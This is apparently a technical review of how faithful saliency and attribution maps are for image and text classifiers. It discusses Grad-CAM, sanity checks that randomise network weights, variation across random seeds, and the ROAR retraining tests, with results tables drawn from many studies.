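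| Method | PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | PASCAL VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

On PASCAL VOC with ResNet50, the plain gradient barely beat the baseline of choosing the centre of the image, while Grad-CAM beat that baseline by about 21 points. With the same network on the harder images, the centre baseline scored 42.4%, the plain gradient 56.8% and Grad-CAM 82.3%. These results, from a separate group, are strong evidence that Grad-CAM finds objects better than the plain gradient does.

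### What people made of the maps

In the first human study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each visualisation showed. Each of the 90 image-category pairs received nine ratings. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation did no better than guessing and Guided Grad-CAM only moderately better.

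In the second study, 54 workers judged whether AlexNet or VGG-16 was more reliable. VGG-16 is more accurate, but the workers saw only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The maps helped people pick the better network, but most of the effect was already present with guided backpropagation alone. Neither study used Grad-CAM's coarse map on its own.

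Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing the maps with occlusion maps, which they made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the class score changed. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods, but this is too strong because the comparison left out the plain gradient and a correlation of 0.25 is weak. Occlusion maps are also smooth, because each value comes from covering a whole patch, so the test probably favours smooth maps over speckled ones.

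### Regions the network cannot use

If the first feature map's gradients in the 2 × 2 example were 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, they would still average 0.5, and Grad-CAM would still give the top left cell a value of 2. But the gradient in that cell would be 0. If the score is a weighted sum of the cells, the 4 there would contribute nothing, so Grad-CAM would highlight a location that doesn't affect the score.

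Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps, so the top left cell gets 4 × 0 = 0. They proved that, for networks with one fully connected layer after the last convolution, HiResCAM marks exactly the cells that raise the class score. Grad-CAM has this guarantee only if the network averages its feature maps before that layer, as CAM requires. On natural photographs, they found that Grad-CAM often produced larger and smoother regions than HiResCAM.

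To show the fault, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet with its connections to the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last feature maps permanently cut. Because receptive fields are large, the remaining five rows still covered all but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The network put the right class first for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the uncut version.

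The researchers then made 200 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. They divided the L2 norm of the map's invisible part by that of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored about 22% and HiResCAM 0%. An even map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM put most of its weight on the visible part, but it still highlighted animals that could not have affected the output.

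HiResCAM also wrongly left the bottom 61% of each image blank, although pixels in more than half of that area could affect the network's output. The layer's cells for those rows had no connection to the output, but some of the pixels there affected cells for higher rows, which did. A map that is exact for a layer's cells is therefore not necessarily exact for pixels.

The fault matters for the 2016 results because it can occur in VGG-16. A standard ResNet avoids it at the last layer by averaging its final feature maps.

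### Good location without better faithfulness

A Grad-CAM map can highlight the right object without showing why the network produced its output. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. But those maps don't explain why the network predicted "airliner". A map also shows only relative strength, so it looks just as bright for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

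*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM and its descendants, lists low resolution and uncertain faithfulness as recurring weaknesses. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether maps that locate the target better are also more faithful. They trained ResNet-50 networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Some of the networks had an extra training objective that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when a scan was flipped or cropped. The training did not use the radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

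| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Location improved clearly, but one faithfulness score improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. The changes in faithfulness were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The two columns also describe different networks, so the scores may partly reflect how each network reacts to damaged scans. Still, the experiment does not support inferring faithfulness from location.

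Akter and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that, in this collection of scans, the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. Their networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the map's highest point fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may be correctly showing that the networks rely on areas outside the tumour.

Tighter maps can be less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ highlighted compact regions around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM did better on both deletion (0.081 against 0.110) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774). The researchers attribute this to the network using the whole hand.

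These scores depend on both the test and the map. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied networks that find defects in images of silicon wafers. Grad-CAM's deletion scores on three networks were between 0.43 and 0.53. RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and records the effect, scored about 0.1. RISE has an advantage here because it builds its maps from the same kind of change that the test makes to the image. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed regions instead of blanking them, the order of the networks reversed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing faithfulness measures.

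More practical evidence comes from the 2016 paper. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%. Balancing the pictures would have helped whatever the maps showed, so the gain confirms the bias but not the exact regions the maps marked. Still, the maps led the researchers to a real fault by marking features a person would not have wanted the network to use.

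## The randomised-network check on images and on text

Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines that hardly depend on which class it is explaining. These outlines could come from the photograph alone, since a simple edge detector produces similar ones without a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes testing whether a map depends on the network by randomising its learned weights and checking whether the map changes.

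### Randomising weights and labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with small random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. They began with the layer that produces the class scores and worked towards the image until all the weights were random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They used Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

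In the label test, a network is trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't be explaining how the images relate to their true labels.

They compared maps with several measures. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, giving 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. The weight test on Inception v3 gave these results:

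| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changed substantially | pass |
| SmoothGrad | changed substantially | pass |
| Grad-CAM | changed | pass |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | kept the object's outline, but the signs became random | mixed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | barely changed | fail |

Guided backpropagation failed on an X-ray as well as on photographs. The X-ray came from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, and the method's maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

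Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad passed less clearly than the table suggests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad's map of a bird became a noisy edge map rather than pure noise. Grad-CAM's result depended on the measure. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, probably in part because maps enlarged from a coarse grid are all smooth. In the label test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's regions became more disconnected.

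Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain why edges survive randomisation. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU to each result and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that multiply that pixel at positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge some are on and some are off, so the values differ, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in deeper networks.

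### What multiplying by the input does

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients keep the outline for a simpler reason. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and one random network has gradients of −2, 3 and −1 there. The products are 0, 0.3 and −0.9. Another random network with gradients of 1, −2 and 2 gives 0, −0.2 and 1.8. The signs flip, but the absolute values rank the pixels by brightness in both maps, so a map that shows only absolute values still looks like the original image.

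Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, measured this effect for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits. With a black baseline, any network gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Those shared zeros alone push the rank correlation of absolute values close to 1. When they counted only nonzero pixels, the correlation fell sharply once they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gives about the same figure (0.424), so the input accounts for the remaining correlation. When they also kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

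Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the weights, but the usual way of drawing its maps hides this. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the test had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy.

### How much a pass is worth

A map of pure random noise would pass the weight test perfectly, because SSIM depends on the covariance between two patches, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) conclude that the test favours speckled maps, including those of the plain gradient and, to a lesser degree, SmoothGrad.

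An occlusion test on three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it fails the weight-randomisation test.

Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the image than to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve the difference. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, a formula derived by Binder and colleagues gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in the next, randomised layer. Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after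 were still strongly correlated, so a faithful map should have changed little. They recommend using the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, and never to rank methods that pass.

Guided backpropagation's failure may also depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that when a picture contains one centred object, the correct map and a random network's map may both mark that object. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso for the trained network but marked both photographs for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but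 the examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights.

Researchers still use the check in ways that Binder and colleagues advised against. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites their critique and calls the check a complementary diagnostic, but then treats its own new methods' unusually low similarity scores as evidence that they depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Low scores could equally come from noisier maps. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, passing the check rules out one serious fault, that the map doesn't depend on the network, but is little evidence that the map is right. As Sarpong and Commey put it, the checks are necessary but not sufficient.

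### The check on a sentiment classifier

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the weight test on an Inception image model and on BERT, a transformer fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They concentrated on Integrated Gradients, which they computed with and without its last step, multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. They repeated the randomisation ten times for each layer.

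On images, the maps made without the multiplier looked random from the third randomised layer on, while the maps made with it still showed the picture. SSIM between the original and randomised maps was about half as high without the multiplier. On text, both kinds of map changed as soon as the researchers randomised the top layer, and the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero. They concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights on text than on images.

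They explain that a pixel's score is shown at that pixel, whereas a word's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding. With random weights, the terms in that sum are randomly positive or negative, so they largely cancel. Embeddings also have no visible structure for the multiplier to carry into the map.

If the gradient entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, multiplying them by a word's embedding and summing gives a score with mean zero and standard deviation s times the embedding's length. That length is the only information about the input left in the map. A pixel's score follows the same rule, with brightness in place of length. Brightness varies from zero to its maximum and traces out the picture, whereas a list of embedding lengths forms no recognisable pattern. Cancellation in the sum therefore matters less than the information in the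 input values that multiply the gradient.

The claim that text maps are more sensitive also rests on different measures for the two kinds of data, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Spearman correlation on both, and it fell to about zero on both once they randomised the top layer, with and without the multiplier. Judged by signed rankings, image maps were therefore as sensitive as text maps. The two differ in how much of the input a person can still see in the map. This is an advantage for text, because a text map has no leftover outline of the input that a reader could mistake for an explanation.

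These text results are for Integrated Gradients. They are only indirect evidence about SmoothGrad and almost no evidence about Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's weights multiply a deep layer's activations rather than the input.

### Infidelity scores near zero

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also scored the maps by infidelity, a measure that Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced. It treats the map Φ as a prediction of how much the output f falls when someone subtracts a perturbation I from the input x, and averages the squared error:

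infidelity = average over I of (I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A perturbation of 2 at x = 2 lowers the output of Sundararajan and colleagues' levelled-off function by 1. The plain gradient misses this fall entirely, so its infidelity is 1, while Integrated Gradients without the multiplier predicts it exactly and scores 0. Lower is better, and the scores depend on which perturbations the tester chooses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still lists the measure in this form.

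For Integrated Gradients with the multiplier, Kokhlikyan and colleagues report these averages over ten inputs:

| Layers randomised | Inception | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Output layer | 0.064 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Output layer and the block below it | 1,234 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| All layers down to the lowest one listed | 1,360,343 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The low text values can't support their interpretation that the explanations were more trustworthy and the network smoother. The trained BERT has the highest infidelity of all the versions they list, so by that reasoning the maps would explain every randomised network better than the trained one.

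The numbers are also suspiciously small. An infidelity of 10⁻¹⁷ corresponds to an error of about three billionths, while the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use can't represent changes smaller than about 60 billionths in a number close to 1. Most likely, the perturbations barely changed the output and the map predicted almost no change. A network that ignored its input would get a perfect score of zero with a blank map.

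Yet the same researchers report an infidelity of 0.747 for the single sentence "it is such a fantastic movie". Squared errors cannot be negative, so an average of ten that included this one would be at least 0.07. Either the sentence was not among the ten, or the two figures come from different calculations.

Integrated Gradients has a further advantage on infidelity. For the version with the multiplier, Kokhlikyan and colleagues perturbed the input by its difference from the baseline. Yeh and colleagues had shown that zero infidelity for that perturbation is equivalent to completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies on any network, trained or not. Any infidelity above zero comes from approximating the integral with a limited number of steps. This fits the image results. Infidelity rose into the millions in randomised networks, whose gradients are noisier, and fell when the researchers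 replaced ReLUs with a smooth alternative. Infidelity also grows with the square of the output's size, so it is hard to compare across networks with differently scaled outputs.

### Text models that differ only in their random start

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion about text. They used four transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies. They added two new layers to each pretrained transformer to produce the class scores. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which hides many sets of words and estimates each word's effect from the changes in the output.

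In one test they trained each model twice, changing only the random starting weights of the new layers. The two versions agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions. In the other test they compared a trained model with a copy whose new layers they had reset to random values. Both tests measured the overlap between the top quarter of tokens in the two maps, meaning the tokens in both lists as a share of those in either. These are the averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset:

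| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14%. At 68% overlap, the maps share about four in five of their top tokens, but the overlap can be much lower for individual texts. For a review sentence that calls a film a "suspense yarn", the plain gradient's top six tokens included "substance" and "coloring" for one model, and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists, an overlap of 20%.

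The more troubling result is that for the gradient methods, a trained model's map resembled the map of a model with random output layers about as much as it resembled the map of another trained model. This seems to contradict Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who saw text maps change as soon as they randomised the top layer, but the designs differ in several ways:

| | Kokhlikyan and colleagues | Zafar and colleagues |
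|---|---|---|
| Weights randomised | output layer, then the transformer's own layers one by one | output layers only |
| Word score | sum over the embedding, with its sign | length of the word's gradient vector, without a sign |
| Comparison of maps | cosine similarity of all the scores | overlap of the top quarter of tokens |
| Texts | averages over ten sentences | up to 1,000 per dataset |

Whether the scores are signed probably matters most. If resetting the output layers exactly reversed the class score, every signed word score would flip and the cosine similarity would be −1, but the gradient vectors would keep their lengths and the overlap would be 100%. More generally, the output layers determine the gradient that enters the transformer, but the transformer, which Zafar and colleagues left unchanged, determines how strongly that gradient reaches each word. KernelSHAP's scores are signed,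 and its overlap fell to 29%. Adebayo and colleagues had also found that, on images, rankings by absolute value survived randomisation but signed rankings did not.

Zafar and colleagues also measured the share of tokens they had to hide, starting with the highest-ranked, before the predicted class changed. They call this share infidelity, although it is unrelated to the squared error that Yeh and colleagues call by the same name. On trained models, the average share was 62% for a random ranking, 48% for the plain gradient, 47% for SmoothGrad, 44% for Integrated Gradients and 27% for KernelSHAP.

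SmoothGrad scored only one point better than the plain gradient, even though the researchers had chosen its noise level to do well on this measure. At the lowest noise level they tried, 0.01, its maps were almost identical to the plain gradient's. They used only ten noisy copies, compared with the 50 that are common for images, so the test may understate the benefit of averaging.

Zafar and colleagues count it as a failure that the maps also beat a random ranking on the models with reset output layers. For BERT on film-review sentences, changing the model's answer required hiding 26% of tokens when KernelSHAP ranked them, compared with 49% for a random ranking. But a network with random output layers still computes something from the words, and a faithful map should find the words that change its answer. The result is a good reason to compare any such score with its value on an untrained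 model, as they recommend, but it isn't evidence that the maps are wrong.

The maps from two trained models could also disagree and both still be faithful. Zafar and colleagues call the two models functionally equivalent, but agreeing on most test labels is a much weaker condition than giving the same output for every input. As they point out, film reviews often contain several words of praise, and the two models may rely on different ones. The overlap between the maps still matters to anyone who wants to know which words signal a good review in general, because examining one trained model isn't enough to find out.

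### Random starts in image networks

Image maps vary with the random start as well. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a network on the same pictures, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training data. They averaged the 30 maps of each photograph and divided the size of this average map by the size of the variation around it, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio. Below 1, the differences between copies are larger than what the copies have in common. On Imagenette, ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the ratios were:

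| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad (averaging Integrated Gradients maps) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, final layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

The ratio determines roughly how similar the maps of two copies will be. For ResNet18, the plain gradient's ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between two maps, SmoothGrad's 0.68 to about 0.32, and Grad-CAM's 2.36 to about 0.85. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy images removes little of the variation between networks, which agrees with what Ye and Farnia found when they trained networks on different halves of ImageNet.

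Grad-CAM's lead is large but partly an effect of the measure. Grad-CAM's last step removes negative values, so its maps can't average out to zero across networks as signed gradients can. A map of random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7. Grad-CAM's ratio is below that on VGG19 (1.37) and well above it on ResNet101 (3.17). On CIFAR-10, its ratio with VGG19 was only 0.82. Woerl and colleagues hand-picked photographs on which even the final-layer Grad-CAM maps of two networks could lead a viewer to different conclusions.

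In smaller experiments, the ratio rose with network width and fell with depth. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it most. Starting all copies from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83 on ResNet18, so the random order of the training data also lowers it.

The proposed remedy is to average the maps of many separately trained networks. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio in proportion to the square root of the number of networks, or about 5.5-fold for 30. The averaged map describes what such networks tend to learn from the data, not what any one of them does.

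## Retraining and mosaic tests on images and on text

Randomising a network's weights tests only whether a map depends on the network. Removing the top-ranked parts of an input is a stricter test, but the output may fall just because the altered input is unlike the training data. Researchers have addressed this problem either by retraining the network on the altered inputs or by joining intact inputs of different classes into a mosaic. Both approaches now exist for images and text.

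### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 and made a map for every training and test image, ranking its pixels by importance. They then replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should fall sharply. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks for every combination of method, dataset and share of pixels.

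With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network had 0.5% accuracy, while a retrained one reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on.

The researchers found the same thing on an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would if they had removed the informative features first. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

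These are the accuracies, in per cent, on the two smaller datasets after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. A lower accuracy indicates a better map.

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| (intact images) | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
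| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse still. On ImageNet, accuracy was 66.75% after removal by the plain gradient, 63.53% after random removal, 11.09% with squared SmoothGrad and 10.41% with VarGrad, where lower accuracy means a better ranking.

### Why squaring changes the result

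SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the noisy copies, so positive and negative values cancel. Squared SmoothGrad squares each gradient before averaging, so they can't. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies, and another has a gradient of 1 in all four:

| Pixel | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
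|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks the steady pixel first, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad rank the fluctuating pixel first. Squared SmoothGrad equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad, so squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad are nearly the same when the average gradient is small, which Hooker and colleagues found to be the case for many images. For the function x + 0.1 sin(100x), wide noise gives a SmoothGrad value of 1, a squared SmoothGrad value of 51 and a VarGrad value of 50.

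VarGrad keeps only the gradient fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away. Smilkov and colleagues had conjectured that these fluctuations are meaningless. The fluctuations may be meaningless as a guide to the slope of the class score, but their size seems to help considerably in locating the useful information in an image. Squared SmoothGrad's success is not evidence that the original method works. The two are easy to confuse, and the unpublished squared variant was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code.

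Ordinary SmoothGrad probably did poorly because of how its pixels were ranked. Hooker and colleagues ranked them from the most positive value to the most negative, so removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative gradients, to which the network may be just as sensitive. A companion experiment, which kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, supports this. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking reached 64.64% accuracy, those trained on only the bottom tenth reached 65.02%, and those trained on a random tenth reached about 38%. Both ends of the ranking held nearly everything needed to recognise the bird, but a ranking passes the test only if the information is concentrated at the top. People who look at SmoothGrad maps of photographs usually see absolute values, which rank the pixels differently.

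Ignoring the sign is not enough by itself, though. A single squared gradient map, made without noisy copies, did only slightly better than random.

### What the retraining score rewards

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task where a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks it out, and the retrained network can get the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. This effect may also have helped the networks trained on a tenth of SmoothGrad's pixels.

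Their alternative, ROAD, fills in the removed pixels so that the network cannot easily detect which ones were removed. It needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%, and its rankings of methods depend less on whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first.

The shape of the removed area matters in another way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

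| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither uses the network, yet at 90% removal the rectangle does about as well as the best methods did on Birdsnap. A large hole is harder to fill in from its surroundings than scattered gaps are. The researchers then blurred the maps from several methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across methods, a simple measure of the removed area's blotchiness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

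Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad benefit from this bias because, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, both tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels. The bias is unlikely to explain all of their lead. Removing only 10% of the pixels with squared SmoothGrad cut accuracy on Birdsnap from 66.65% to 42.88%, 17 points lower than removing scattered pixels at random. On CUB-200, removing a random rectangle of that size left accuracy only about 10 points lower than removing scattered pixels. The datasets and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that squared SmoothGrad does find the bird.

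Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two later studies, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), tested it on the small images of CIFAR-10 and found it among the best methods. In the second study, networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, whereas removing the pixels Grad-CAM chose clearly lowered accuracy. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps gave it a small advantage over their own method, and the advantage disappeared when they smoothed their own maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, presumably because its maps are already coarse. Grad-CAM's good ROAR scores therefore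 reflect both finding the right region and removing it in one piece.

### Masking words and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with a mask token, which kept the text the same length, and retrained. They used two models: a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) with an attention layer, and RoBERTa, a transformer. RoBERTa had been pretrained with the same mask token, so masked text was closer to its training data than blanked photographs are to an image network's.

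They also changed ROAR to deal with redundancy. When either of two words is enough for a positive prediction, a faithful map may mark only one of them, and a model retrained without that word can still use the other. So after masking each further 10% of the tokens, they retrained the model and computed new maps from it before choosing the next tokens. On the artificial dataset with 16 features, this recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not. On one real dataset of long health records, the plain gradient passed the test only with the recursive version.

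Their summary score compares the accuracy curve with the one for random masking. A score of 0 means that the map did no better than random. A score of 100% would mean that masking the first few tokens already did as much damage as masking all of them. These are some of the averages over five runs, in per cent:

| Task | LSTM, plain gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, plain gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
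|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes from health records | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Questions that need two facts from a story | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| Questions that need three facts from a story | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

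The better gradient method depended fairly consistently on the task. With both models, Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient on sentiment, and the plain gradient did better on the diabetes records and the story questions. The model also mattered. On a second set of health records, about anaemia, Integrated Gradients had the higher average with the LSTM, and the plain gradient did with RoBERTa. On the sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients was worse than random with the LSTM but the best method with RoBERTa. For the LSTM, attention weights had the highest average on five of the eight tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that no method deserves a general recommendation, and that Integrated Gradients, which took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, was rarely worth the extra computation. Some of the differences are uncertain. The −27.9 in the last row,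 for example, has a confidence interval from about −77 to −10.

The leak that Rong and colleagues described on images also occurs on text, because the maps explain the true label. If a map marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the test masks "bad" in negative reviews and may leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. In one of the story tasks, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly as more tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can make a map look less faithful than it is, but can never make it look more faithful.

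Both versions of the test measure accuracy on retrained networks, not on the network that the first maps describe, so they judge a method on a kind of model and a dataset rather than on one trained model. No one yet knows whether the preference for solid blocks carries over to text. Song and colleagues tested only images and left the question open. A run of missing words is harder to guess than scattered missing words, but other sentences in a long review may still reveal the verdict.

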